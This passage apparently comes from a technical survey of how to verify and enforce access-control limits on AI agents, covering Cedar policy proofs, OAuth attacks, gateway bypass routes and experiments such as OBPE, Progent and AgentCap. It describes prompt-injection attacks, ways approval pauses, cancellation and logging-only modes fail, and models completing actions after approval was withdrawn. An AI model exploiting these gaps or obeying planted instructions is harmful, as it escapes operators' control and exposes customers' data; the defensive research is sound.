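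Cedar achieves this partly by excluding general loops and using a schema to fix in advance what kinds of objects exist and what attributes they have. Each operation in a policy then has a counterpart that solvers can handle.

Groups are harder to analyze, because Cedar lets teams contain other teams but no team may contain itself, even indirectly. A policy that applies only when Team A is inside Team B and Team B is inside Team A can never apply, but a solver without this rule would report that it could. Stating the rule for every conceivable team would make the problem undecidable, so Cutler and colleagues state it only for the finitely many objects that the policies under analysis can look up. This is enough because the other objects can't affect the result.

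In 2024, the translation had been proved sound and complete only on paper. Torlak has since proved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and extended the proof to five complete analyses, including the one for disjointness. On Cedar's published examples, a typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve.

Policies written in more expressive languages are harder to check against every possible request. Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, lets policy writers define their own ways of combining rules and searching data. But it is based on a logic language called Datalog, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. An analysis tool for all of Rego would therefore probably fail to reach an answer for some policies or raise false alarms.

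The same trade-off may affect newer rules for agents. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes policies that can restrict the sequence of an agent's actions and call a service that looks for inappropriate content in free text. A solver can't determine from the policy what that service will decide about a particular message. It could treat the decision as unknown and check that the forbidden requests are impossible whatever the service decides, but the proof then couldn't rely on the content filter to block anything.

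### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about a policy depends on the definitions the policy uses as well as its text. In an example based on GitHub permissions, Cutler and colleagues replace two rules, one for writing to a repository and one for sorting its issues, with a single rule that covers both. The solver shows that the two versions allow the same requests. They then add a new action to the schema and place it under "write". The combined rule covers the new action, but the original pair doesn't, because each of those rules names one exact action. The earlier proof no longer applies, even though nobody has edited either version of the policy. Giving an agent a new tool could invalidate a proof in the same way.

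The application also supplies the facts that a policy uses. For example, Cedar gets the owner of ticket 9001 from the ticket system. The solver covers every possible value of the `company` field and can prove that the agent never reads a ticket unless that field is A. It can't prove that the field is correct, so the proof doesn't protect against tickets filed under the wrong company.

The running engine must also implement the language as the model describes it, which needs separate evidence.

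None of this helps if the policy doesn't match what the operator intended. Many operators now describe a rule in plain English and let a language model write the policy. AgentCore offers this for Cedar policies. According to AWS, AgentCore then checks that the policy refers to real tools and parameters, and uses a solver to find policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. These checks catch obvious mistakes, but a policy can pass them all and still grant the wrong access.

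*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a sentence that lets someone see only a patient's medical identifier becomes a rule that grants access to the whole record. That rule contradicts nothing, so a test for contradictions would pass it. In an earlier project, the researchers put errors of this kind into correct policies, and five consistency tests caught only 9.2% of the errors.

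*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), which evaluates a translation system on 372 access rules in English, also concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting the English, not writing the code.

A person can catch more of these errors by reviewing the requirement before any policy exists. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system that breaks an English requirement into small, checkable statements for review. A model then writes Cedar policies until a solver confirms that they meet those statements. The system's policies were equivalent to an independently prepared reference in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The other 22 policies may have been too strict rather than too broad, but an operator couldn't tell which without inspecting them.

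The review matters because a solver only compares one formal statement with another. If a model treats "company A's tickets" as "tickets that mention company A" when writing both the policy and the property, the solver will find no violation, even though both are wrong. Someone who understands the promise to company B should write or approve the forbidden set independently of whoever drafts the policy.

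### What an auditor should receive

A screenshot that says "PASS" is of little use without the question that the solver answered. For the support agent, the operator could provide the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property in words | The agent's credential permits no read of a ticket whose `company` field names any company except A |
| Property in logic | "P and F" is unsatisfiable, with the full formulas for P and F |
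| Policies | The exact text and version of every policy that can affect the request, and of the schema |
| Result | "Unsatisfiable", with the date and the names and versions of the analysis tool and the solver |
| Assumptions | The `company` field is correct, the model matches the running engine, the solver is correct, and the data is well formed |

The last assumption comes from Torlak's theorems, which require that the data contain every object that the policies and the data refer to, and that no group contain itself. The theorems also assume that the solver is correct. A counterexample is easy to confirm, because anyone can evaluate the policy on that one request. An "unsatisfiable" result is harder to confirm, but some solvers can write out a proof that a simpler program can check. Running a second solver and comparing the answers also helps. Zelkova runs several solvers but accepts whichever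 answer comes first, so it doesn't provide that cross-check.

The auditor should also check that the property can fail. If someone types `ticket/` instead of `tickets/` when defining the forbidden set F, the set will contain no real tickets. The solver will then report "unsatisfiable" for any policy limited to paths that begin with `tickets/`, even one that permits every company's tickets. The auditor can detect this error by running the same check on a policy known to be wrong, such as the original `tickets/A*`. The solver should return another company's ticket.

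Since a typical check takes less than a second, the auditor can repeat it instead of relying on the operator's result. The auditor should take the policies from the live system, because the copy in the operator's files may be out of date.

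## Code and wiring: whether the running system enforces the policy

Even if a solver has proved that a Cedar policy never lets the agent read company B's tickets, the agent may read them if the program that applies the policy evaluates a rule incorrectly or a request never reaches that program.

### Two versions of Cedar's engine

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cedar's developers checked its engine by writing it twice. One version is a model of about 1,700 lines in Lean, which serves as the specification. The other is the production code, nearly 16,000 lines of Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. The Rust version is longer because it includes optimisations, diagnostic messages and parts that the model leaves out, such as the policy parser.

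The team proved seven properties of the Lean model. For example, the model refuses any request that matches a forbid policy, even if a permit policy also matches ("forbid overrides permit"). It also refuses any request that no permit policy matches ("default deny"). The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. Another proof covers the validator, which checks policies against the schema before anyone uses them. A policy that passes never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number, if the requests conform to the schema.

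No proof connects the Lean model to the Rust code. Instead, a test program generates millions of combinations of policies, data and requests, runs both versions on each, and reports any disagreement. The proof work exposed four bugs, all in the validator, and random testing exposed 21 more in various components. In one case, the Rust code accepted internet addresses containing octal numbers and the model did not. Since 010 means 8 in octal and 10 in decimal, a rule about a range of addresses could have applied to the wrong machines.

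Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the testing missed. One was in the production code for `in`, the operation that checks whether an object belongs to a group. The generators had never produced an input that triggered it. The number of tests can also be misleading. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions that one generator produced were just "true" or "false", which exercise very little code. A newer generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

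The evidence linking the model to the code therefore suggests that the two rarely disagree, but doesn't prove that they never do. It is strong for the support agent's policy, which only compares a few values for equality, and weaker for a policy that depends on nested groups or address ranges.

### A forbid rule that fails to run

If Cedar can't evaluate a policy, for instance because the policy reads a field that a ticket lacks, it ignores that policy and decides from the others. Cedar's security guide lists this behaviour, "skip on error", among the things developers must understand. Skipping a permit policy can't widen access, but skipping a forbid policy can. Suppose the operator had written the support agent's limit as an exception:

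```text
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent-a",
  action == Action::"readTicket",
  resource
);
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent-a",
  action == Action::"readTicket",
  resource
) when { resource.company != Company::"A" };
```

This works for every ticket with a `company` field. If an import from an old system leaves that field off one of company B's tickets, the forbid policy causes an error, Cedar skips it, and the permit policy lets the agent read the ticket. A policy that permits a read only when `company` is A would also cause an error on that ticket, but Cedar would then refuse the read.

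The validator would catch the mistake if the schema marked the field as optional, but it gives no warning if the schema wrongly marks the field as required. According to Cedar's source code, version 4.11.0 of the engine can handle a policy error only by skipping the policy. The engine reports which policies failed, so the cloud software blog One Cloud Please suggests that developers consider overriding an "allow" whenever the response contains an error.

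### Proofs about the production code

In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues judged that tools for verifying Rust directly weren't ready, partly because they couldn't handle much of the standard library. Such tools have since improved a lot. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) report verifying 16,700 lines of Rust written for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. That is slightly more code than Cedar's engine had in 2024.

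Tools translate the Rust code into Lean, AI agents write the proofs, and Lean's small kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agents. At first, verifying one layer of one algorithm took about six months. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review.

People still have to review the specification and the main theorems. They also have to trust the Rust compiler, the translation tools and hand-written descriptions of some library functions. The translation doesn't support concurrency, which a gateway needs to handle many requests at once.

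It now looks feasible to prove that Cedar's decision code matches its Lean model, because the code is about the right size and the specification already exists. An auditor can reasonably ask a vendor why it offers only tests for the small core that makes each decision.

### What the OAuth proofs assume

An engine's decision depends on the token it receives, so a flaw in how clients obtain tokens can undermine a correct engine. In *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*, Fett, Küsters and Schmitz (2016) found four attacks on OAuth while trying to prove it secure in a mathematical model of browsers, servers and attackers.

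| Attack | What goes wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 307 redirect | After login, the authorisation server redirects the browser with status code 307, so the browser sends the user's password on to a malicious client | Redirect with code 303, which drops the password |
| Mix-up | A client that works with several authorisation servers sends an honest server's authorisation code to the attacker's server | Name the issuer in the response and have the client check it |
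| State leak | A link reveals the secret value that protects the user's session, and the attacker uses it to log the user in to the attacker's account | Accept the value only once and limit what browsers reveal when they follow links |
| Session integrity | The client guesses the authorisation server from the address the browser returns to, which the attacker can choose | Record the user's choice of server at the start |

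Fett and colleagues proved that, with these fixes, OAuth protects the user's data, login and session against the attackers in their model. The proof assumes that developers follow the published security recommendations, and it doesn't cover actual code. Adoption can also be slow. MCP didn't add its rule on checking the issuer's name until ten years later.

Researchers have since found attacks that the 2016 analysis didn't cover. In 2026, the German science news service idw reported that Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele had described a new class of attack called audience injection. It affects clients that authenticate by signing a short statement addressed to an authorisation server. A malicious server tricks the client into signing a statement addressed to an honest server, then uses it to impersonate the client there. The IETF draft *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026) lists this attack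 first among those that the existing guidance doesn't cover.

The support agent's program also authenticates with a key, but the attack works only if the program connects to a malicious authorisation server. The operator can prevent that by restricting the program to one fixed server. An agent that connects to arbitrary MCP servers is more exposed. Even a successful attacker would get only company A's tickets, because the honest server would issue a token limited to company A.

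Many faults arise in the code around the protocol. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examines how deployed servers implement OAuth. It cites earlier work which found that MCP servers commonly reuse a cached authorisation for later calls, regardless of who makes them. A proof about OAuth can't rule this out, because the error occurs after the server has received a valid token.

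### Routes around the gateway

With AgentCore Policy, which AWS made generally available in March 2026, a gateway blocks every tool call unless a Cedar policy permits it. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway even leaves out of the agent's tool list any tool that the policies would always refuse. But all this applies only to traffic routed through the gateway. To show that the agent has no other route, the operator needs evidence for each of these:

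| What must be true | Useful evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's machine can connect only to the gateway and the model | Egress rules, which control outgoing connections, and failed attempts to connect elsewhere | A permitted destination that forwards requests |
| The agent can reach no other secret | The full contents of a freshly built machine, including its environment variables and shared folders | Keys that arrive later in a tool's results, or that the cloud platform hands out on request |
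| No second tool reaches the same data | A list of all tools, with the account that each one uses | A tool that calls another tool |
| The policy's terms match what each tool does | The gateway's configuration and the tool's code | An argument that the policy checks but the tool ignores |

Egress rules can be the strongest of these, because a rule that blocks every unlisted destination also covers destinations nobody thought of. A search for secrets is weaker because it finds only keys whose form or location the searcher anticipated, and the stray token at PocketOS was in an unrelated file. The two kinds of evidence still support each other, since a forgotten database key does little harm on a machine that can't connect to the database.

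The match between policy and tool needs more care than it may seem to. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway itself, and the tool's arguments appear under `context.input`. A rule that reads a ticket's own `company` field would therefore work in a ticket system that runs Cedar itself, but not at this gateway. There, the operator might write this condition instead:

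```text
when { context.input.company == "A" }
```

AWS points out that the model writes the tool's arguments but doesn't control the facts in the user's token. This condition checks only the company the model names, so a request for "company A, ticket 9001" would again reach company B's ticket if the tool finds tickets by number alone. To prevent this, the tool has to take the company from the token, or the ticket system has to check who owns the ticket.

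The auditor should also check that enforcement is on. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a `LOG_ONLY` mode in which the engine records whether it would allow each call but doesn't enforce the decision. Operators can also put a single policy in this mode. A denial in the log therefore doesn't prove that the gateway blocked the call.

### Rules about sequences

AgentCore's Dogwood policies can restrict the sequence of an agent's actions. They rely on a record of the agent's earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a rule that permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same stock and quantity within the past hour. The rule as written doesn't use up the approval, so one approval would seem to permit the same sale repeatedly for an hour.

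Rules about sequences of requests are harder to get right than rules about single requests. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 limit on an agent's transfers. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, an agent can request three transfers of $2,000 at once, and the gateway allows all of them because none has finished. If the rule adds up the amounts requested, the gateway refuses the third.

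The history also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A new session starts with no history, so a rule that requires an earlier approval safely blocks the request. But a rule that forbids sending messages after reading private data would allow the message, even if the agent read the data in an earlier session. The operator's own code must therefore set the identifier, and the agent must not be able to change it. Even within one session, a condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours, so this gateway can't enforce "never send after reading" indefinitely.

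InfoQ also notes that Cedar's analysis tools don't work on policies with these conditions. An operator can still prove the fixed limits by using history only in forbid policies. Forbid policies can only remove permissions, so a proof that the plain Cedar policies permit nothing in F remains valid.

### Between the check and the effect

A check at time t₁ shows that a request is permitted under the data and permissions at t₁. If the service carries out the request later, at t₂, the claim about F requires that the request also be permitted at t₂. The gap may be a few milliseconds for a ticket read, or hours when a person approves an action that the agent performs later.

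*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories about approvals in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have cancelled it. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved running it. In the other 12, nothing changed between the approval and the action, but the product did something the approval hadn't covered, such as running a command with arguments the user never saw. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so this sample doesn't indicate how common the problem is in other products.

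Rechecking authority just before acting narrows the gap between check and action but doesn't close it. Santos-Grueiro tested this on a browser, a ticket service and a system of cooperating agents. When authority lapsed after the recheck, all three still carried out the action. When each system checked authority and made the change in one indivisible step, it refused every unauthorised action and still performed all 12 authorised ones. A database can do this by locking the approval record until it has written the change.

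The check must also confirm that a single approval meets every condition, as Santos-Grueiro's design requires. Suppose approval 3 is live but covers an old version of a ticket, while approval 4 covers the current version but has been revoked. A program that checks separately whether any approval is live and whether any approval matches the current version would find both conditions met, even though no live approval covers the change.

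If one service holds the approvals and another holds the data, a single lock can't cover both. The approval service can instead issue a reservation that works once, for one exact action, and expires soon. Someone might withdraw the approval while the reservation is still valid, so the operator has to accept a short delay before a withdrawal takes effect. If the reservation lasts for τ and the clocks are accurate to within ε, the action can happen no later than τ + 2ε after the approval service issues the reservation. In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, the added checks took less than a millisecond on average, in a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

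A machine-checked proof in Lean shows that this design blocks every unauthorised change, assuming that every change goes through the protected service and that the policy lists every relevant fact. The proof doesn't cover the Python programs that implement the design. It also doesn't depend on the model detecting that an approval no longer holds. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol that the approval no longer held reduced its unauthorised completions on an unprotected service from 25 to 1 in 36 runs, but even a model that follows every notice can act on an approval that someone withdraws after its last check.

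### Stop buttons and approval pauses

Agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents, offer controls for pausing, cancelling or timing out a run. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks and found that no framework's controls prevented further actions in every case.

The most serious failure occurs when actions run in parallel. Suppose an agent proposes to look up a customer and issue a refund, and one branch of its program pauses for approval. In all five frameworks that ask for approval before acting, the pause stopped only its own branch, so an action on the other branch went ahead before anyone could reject it. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, one of the five. During the pause, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval request ran, but none of the 363 later actions on the paused branch did.

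With real models proposing the actions, 215 of 1,200 runs produced an action during the pause. The count ranged from none of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o, now an old model. Khan chose tasks likely to trigger the failure, and the test program placed the important action alongside the approval request instead of after it, so the results show that the failure can happen but don't establish how often it does. On a separate set of customer-service tasks, the models mostly made changes one at a time.

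Cancelling was also unreliable. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread could finish after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires only that no new tool starts after a stop, and reports tests that support it, but one stop test failed once in ten grouped runs and nobody found the cause.

Khan's remedy is a separate program, SoundGate, that holds each action until someone decides whether to allow it. It stopped every such action in the same 1,200 runs. As with Cedar, the proofs cover a model of the program, and tests compare that model with the Rust code. The two agreed on all 12 million operations tested. SoundGate works only if every action goes through it. The operating system can enforce this for network connections, but the operator has to close other channels, such as shared files.

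These failures matter to the claim about F only if F depends on an approval or a stop. The support agent has no permission to send replies, so it can't send one even if the approval pause fails. If its token included that permission, the promise that it never sends an unapproved reply would depend on the framework's pause. It would be safer for the authorisation server to issue a token for one particular reply after a staff member approves it. To stop the agent altogether, the operator should cancel the run and block the agent's credential at the gateway, then check for requests that had already gone through.

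## Controlled experiments with restricted agents

An experiment can run a whole system, while proofs and code reviews each cover only part of it. Researchers give an agent tasks, usually plant malicious text in what it reads, and count what gets through with and without a restriction. The counts can reveal gaps that nobody thought to look for. They also show how much useful work a restriction blocks, which matters to an operator although none of the five conditions covers it.

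### A ceiling set by the data's owner

Millstone and colleagues at the software company Redpanda tested a design they call out-of-band policy enforcement (OBPE). A proxy outside the model handles every tool call and reply. It can allow each call, refuse it or hold it for approval. It can also narrow a query before sending it, and remove records, fields or pieces of text from the reply before the model reads it.

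The proxy applies two policies. The data's owner writes one, which sets the most that any agent may do. Whoever builds an agent can add another, which can only take permissions away. If O is the set of exchanges that the owner's policy allows and O′ is the set that both policies allow, then

O′ ⊆ O.

Millstone and colleagues prove this for a model of the design, assuming among other things that an agent can't choose which policy applies to it. An operator who keeps the forbidden set F out of O therefore doesn't have to check what each agent's builder wrote.

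The experiment used 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products for tracking issues and service requests. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, all now superseded. The researchers ran every task three times under each of 17 combinations of model and set-up, for a total of 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, both groups of agents had the same six data-handling rules in their prompts, but only one group worked through the proxy.

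The researchers counted a trace failure if the logs showed that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or the backend carried out a forbidden change. A separate model judged whether the agent had done the task. "Safe and useful" means that the agent did the permitted work without a trace failure and without revealing a protected fact by paraphrasing it.

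| Outcome, all four models | No rules, no proxy | Rules in prompt | Rules in prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change carried out | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Safe and useful | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

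The written rules made the models more discreet in their answers but had little effect on what they read or did, while the proxy changed both. Some scenarios had many variants and others only one, so the researchers also compared matching tasks and gave each scenario equal weight. By that measure, OBPE reduced trace failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9. Safe and useful completion rose by 21.8 points, or by 19.1 according to a second judge.

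On 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker that could rephrase its requests for up to 15 turns. The attacker caused a trace failure in 173 of 231 completed runs without the proxy and in 2 of 227 with it. Those two were the only trace failures with OBPE in the main comparison.

A further test on Sonnet added the proxy's functions in stages. Controls on operations and records, which are roughly what a well-scoped token provides, left 46.7% of trials free of trace failures. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and blocking certain writes raised it to 88.6%, and masking passwords and similar patterns in free text raised it to 100%. A token that permits reading a ticket also exposes any password the customer typed into it. The researchers don't treat the 100% as a guarantee, because a pattern can miss a secret written in an unexpected way.

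### What still got through

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full proxy, an agent's answer contained a protected email address that the agent had never seen but had worked out from a person's visible name and the company's usual address format. No system carried out a forbidden request, so these cases don't contradict the claim about F. They would contradict a claim of noninterference, meaning that the answer reveals nothing about the hidden address.

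A leak through row counts is harder to classify. One agent searched for records whose hidden email field contained certain text, and reported two matches for "@partner", one for "yara" and one for "singh". The proxy removed the field from the replies, but the database still used it to choose the rows. If F contains only replies that show the field, the claim held. If F also contains queries that test the field, the policy permitted a forbidden request, so the condition that Perm(c) and F do not overlap was never met.

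The support agent could have the same problem if its search tool returned only company A's tickets but reported the number of matches across all companies. An attacker could then learn whether any of company B's tickets mention a particular product. An operator who cares about this leak should put such searches in F. Millstone and colleagues suggest rounding the counts, setting a minimum group size or limiting repeated queries, but tested none of these.

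A fault in the test database bears more directly on the five conditions. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the database mishandled a query after the proxy had combined the agent's filter with the policy's. In 65 of these, it applied a broader filter than the proxy had requested, so the enforcement differed from the policy. The logs show no protected data reaching a model, presumably because the proxy also filters the returned records. Excluding all 116 trials changes the reduction in trace failures only from 41.2 to 40.5 points. An auditor should give the fault more weight than that difference suggests, because on a live system it could recur with every query of the same form.

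The researchers also put deliberate faults into the proxy's code, and their tests caught all 23 that changed its behaviour. This is more direct evidence that the check enforces the policy than the low failure rate is. But Redpanda's staff designed both the proxy and the experiment. The released version also can't resume a call after someone approves it, so the experiment provides no evidence about approvals.

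### When a model chooses the scope

People wrote OBPE's policies before the trials. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a classifier that reads each task's description and chooses permissions for it. The test data were 600 task prompts for six departments of a fictional company. Each prompt had a label listing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had a weighted exposure of 31.

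A fixed ceiling for each department removed 27.9% of that exposure on average. Noyan then trained RoBERTa-large, a language model small enough for a company to run itself, as a classifier on 500 of the prompts and tested it on the other 100. The ceilings and the classifier together removed 84.4%.

The 84.4% includes permissions that the tasks needed. The classifier alone withheld at least one such permission on 21% of the test tasks, and adding the ceilings raised this to 23%. Before the experiment, Noyan had set two requirements for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and the classifier's precision, the share of its grants that are correct, should average at least 90%. No setting of the classifier met both. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a needed permission on 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one on 42%, compared with 23% for the trained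 classifier at the same settings.

Every prompt described a legitimate task, so the experiment gives no evidence about attacks. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much access if an attacker altered the task description. For the support agent, a customer's message might be part of that description.

This changes what an operator can claim for every input. Let g(x) be the set of requests that the classifier's chosen permissions would allow after it reads x, and let K be the set that the department's ceiling allows. The agent's permissions are g(x) ∩ K, and for every x,

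g(x) ∩ K ⊆ K.

If K contains nothing in F, the claim holds whatever the classifier chooses. Otherwise, it holds only if the classifier never grants a forbidden request, so it again depends on the input x. The 27.9% reduction from the ceilings therefore applies to every input, but the classifier's further reduction of 56.5 points was measured on a sample of legitimate tasks.

Noyan's design also includes fixed prohibitions that apply regardless of the task description, so an operator could count them as part of the ceiling. One removes permission to make web requests from any grant that also allows reading the database, except in the department whose work requires both. The prohibitions had no effect when added to the trained classifier, because it never granted a forbidden pair of permissions in the test. Applied to the ceilings alone, they reduced exposure in three departments by 11.5% to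 13.6%.

### Policies that can narrow without approval

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design that limits the damage when a model chooses badly. A model writes a policy from the user's request, listing the permitted tools and restricting their arguments. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new policy. An SMT solver then checks whether the new policy adds permissions, the same kind of comparison as AWS's "no new access" check. If it adds none, it takes effect automatically; otherwise, it requires approval.

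If the operator configures Progent to reject every expansion, the first policy for a given user request limits the whole run, and no text the agent reads later can widen it. This is a stronger guarantee than a classifier offers by itself, but it depends on the first policy. Before the agent starts, the operator could run one more solver check to confirm that this policy permits nothing in F.

Progent also accepts fixed policies that apply to every task. If no fixed rule covers a call, the algorithm passes it to the model-written policy, which may allow it, although Shi and colleagues state that the combined policy never permits more than the fixed one. Only explicit prohibitions therefore limit what the model-written policy can allow, and an operator would have to write all of F as prohibitions.

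In tests with GPT-4o reported in the latest version of the paper, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. On Agent Security Bench, it reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

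For these tests, the researchers approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, and wrote no fixed prohibitions. The results therefore measure how well a model writes policies but don't test the guarantee that a policy can't grow without approval. When the first policy was kept fixed, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. None succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to consider.

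### Asking about calls the agent never made

An attack can fail because the policy blocks the harmful call, or because the model ignores the attack even though the policy would have allowed the call. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, separate these two explanations by submitting possible calls directly to a defence, without running an agent. They used 97 AgentDojo tasks to generate 10,471 tests, each pairing a call with a point in the task.

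In one task, the user asks the agent to adjust a rent payment according to the landlord's notice. The correct call changes the payment to 1,200. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its policies, Progent allowed that call, but it would also have allowed a payment of 12,000, zero or 0.01.

Across the benchmark, Progent would have allowed every harmful call needed for 34 of 609 planted attacks. To measure unnecessary permissions more generally, Sharma and colleagues gave each unneeded call a weight w(c), from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment, and computed

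leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls tested).

Progent's leakage was 10.3%, compared with 35.5% for a policy that restricted tool names but not arguments. These figures depend on which calls were labeled unneeded. AgentDojo's own scoring could confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest follow from rules that the researchers wrote. An unneeded call is also not necessarily in F, since reading an account balance might be unnecessary but harmless.

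The researchers then ran each defence again on identical input. Across three Progent runs, each pair gave the same answer for 92.5% to 95.3% of the calls. The scope can therefore change even when the input doesn't, and a proof about one generated policy doesn't cover the next. The operator would need to check each policy as the system produces it, or rely on a fixed upper limit on the scope.

### A new token for every call

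*AgentCap*, from researchers at Virginia Tech, uses policies written by people. The agent has no standing permission to use a tool. For each call, a policy engine checks the request and issues a signed token that covers one action on one resource and expires within seconds or minutes. A gateway verifies the token before the tool runs.

The policy can also restrict where a tool call's argument comes from. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the recipient's account must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request. An account that appears only in a document the agent read fails the check. A limit on tool names could not separate the legitimate payment from the attacker's, because both use the same tool.

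The researchers tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions. They ran each test once.

| Benchmark | Model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% |

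The results for GPT-4o are a reason not to read the two zeros as evidence for "never". Some of its failures involved attacks that only tried to make the model write certain text, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. In others, the attacker chose an argument that the policy didn't restrict, or used a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. The researchers wrote the policies before the runs and didn't change them afterwards, so the same gaps were presumably open when they tested GPT-5.4, although it made none of the harmful calls that the gaps allowed. If F contained those calls, the condition that Perm(c) and F do not overlap was false for both models.

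The researchers also wrote smaller scenarios to test particular mechanisms. AgentCap blocked three malicious calls, nine attempts to widen or reuse delegated permissions and two forbidden combinations of permissions. These 14 attempts confirm that the mechanisms work in the cases the designers had in mind. They are limited evidence about other cases because they are few and closely follow the design.

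### A key the agent could not find

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* tests a different condition of the argument, that the agent can use no credential other than c. Staff at Corvic AI examined the company's own credential broker, Corvic Security Vault, in their own account. They ran fixed test code where an agent's code would run, and no model attempted an attack.

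In the main test, the code called GitHub without holding a key, and the broker added one outside the code's view. The call succeeded. The code also searched its environment variables and its own outgoing request for the key and found nothing. It then called two websites that return whatever request they receive, and neither response contained the key.

The successful call matters because a broker that did nothing would also leak nothing. In the other experiment, which used an economic data service, the code searched more widely. It found no key in common file locations, and its requests to two cloud platforms' credential services timed out. But the call to the data service failed because the broker put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address. The absence of leaks in that experiment is weaker evidence, since nobody had shown that the key worked.

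All 16 security checks across the two experiments gave the expected result. The experiments didn't test whether the key is sent along if GitHub redirects a request to another address, or whether the broker keeps different customers' keys apart. They also give no evidence about whether the credential's scope is narrow enough. The researchers scored the risk from a connection with too many permissions at 20 out of 25 without the broker and 15 with it.

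### What restriction costs

OBPE's fall in task fulfilment, from 79.1% to 60.9%, overstates the useful work lost. Twelve of the 71 tasks called for something the policy was meant to refuse or hold for approval, and no agent behind the proxy completed any of them. If the unrestricted agents completed all 12, these tasks would account for 17 points of the 18-point fall. Agents behind the proxy fulfilled 71.7% of the tasks in which it was meant to alter a request or reply. They fulfilled 90% of the tasks in which it was meant to change nothing, but five such tasks are too few to predict the effect on ordinary work.

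Noyan's results show more clearly that the classifier blocks needed permissions far more often than the fixed ceilings do. The classifier blocked one on 21 of its 100 test tasks, while the ceilings alone did so on only 5 of the 600 tasks. A ceiling can be broad because it only has to exclude what no one in the department should do. A classifier meant to grant only the minimum will sometimes grant too little, and someone then has to add the missing permission.

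The fixed prohibitions blocked more legitimate tasks when Noyan applied them to the ceilings alone, between 6% and 31% in the three departments they affected. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would have used only one permission from the forbidden pair. A gateway that blocked an agent only when it tried to use the second permission would have let those 56 tasks continue, but Noyan didn't test one.

Estimates of how much Progent reduces task completion vary widely. *AgentCap* reports that an agent using GPT-4o completed 68.04% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with Progent and 78.35% with AgentCap, because Progent's generated policies often refused legitimate arguments. Sharma and colleagues found that agents completed 87.6% of tasks both without Progent and with it when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies, but 82.5% when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them. AgentCap also reduced completion of ordinary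 tasks, by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model and benchmark. Its designers had read the benchmark's tasks before writing the policies, which an operator couldn't do with future requests.

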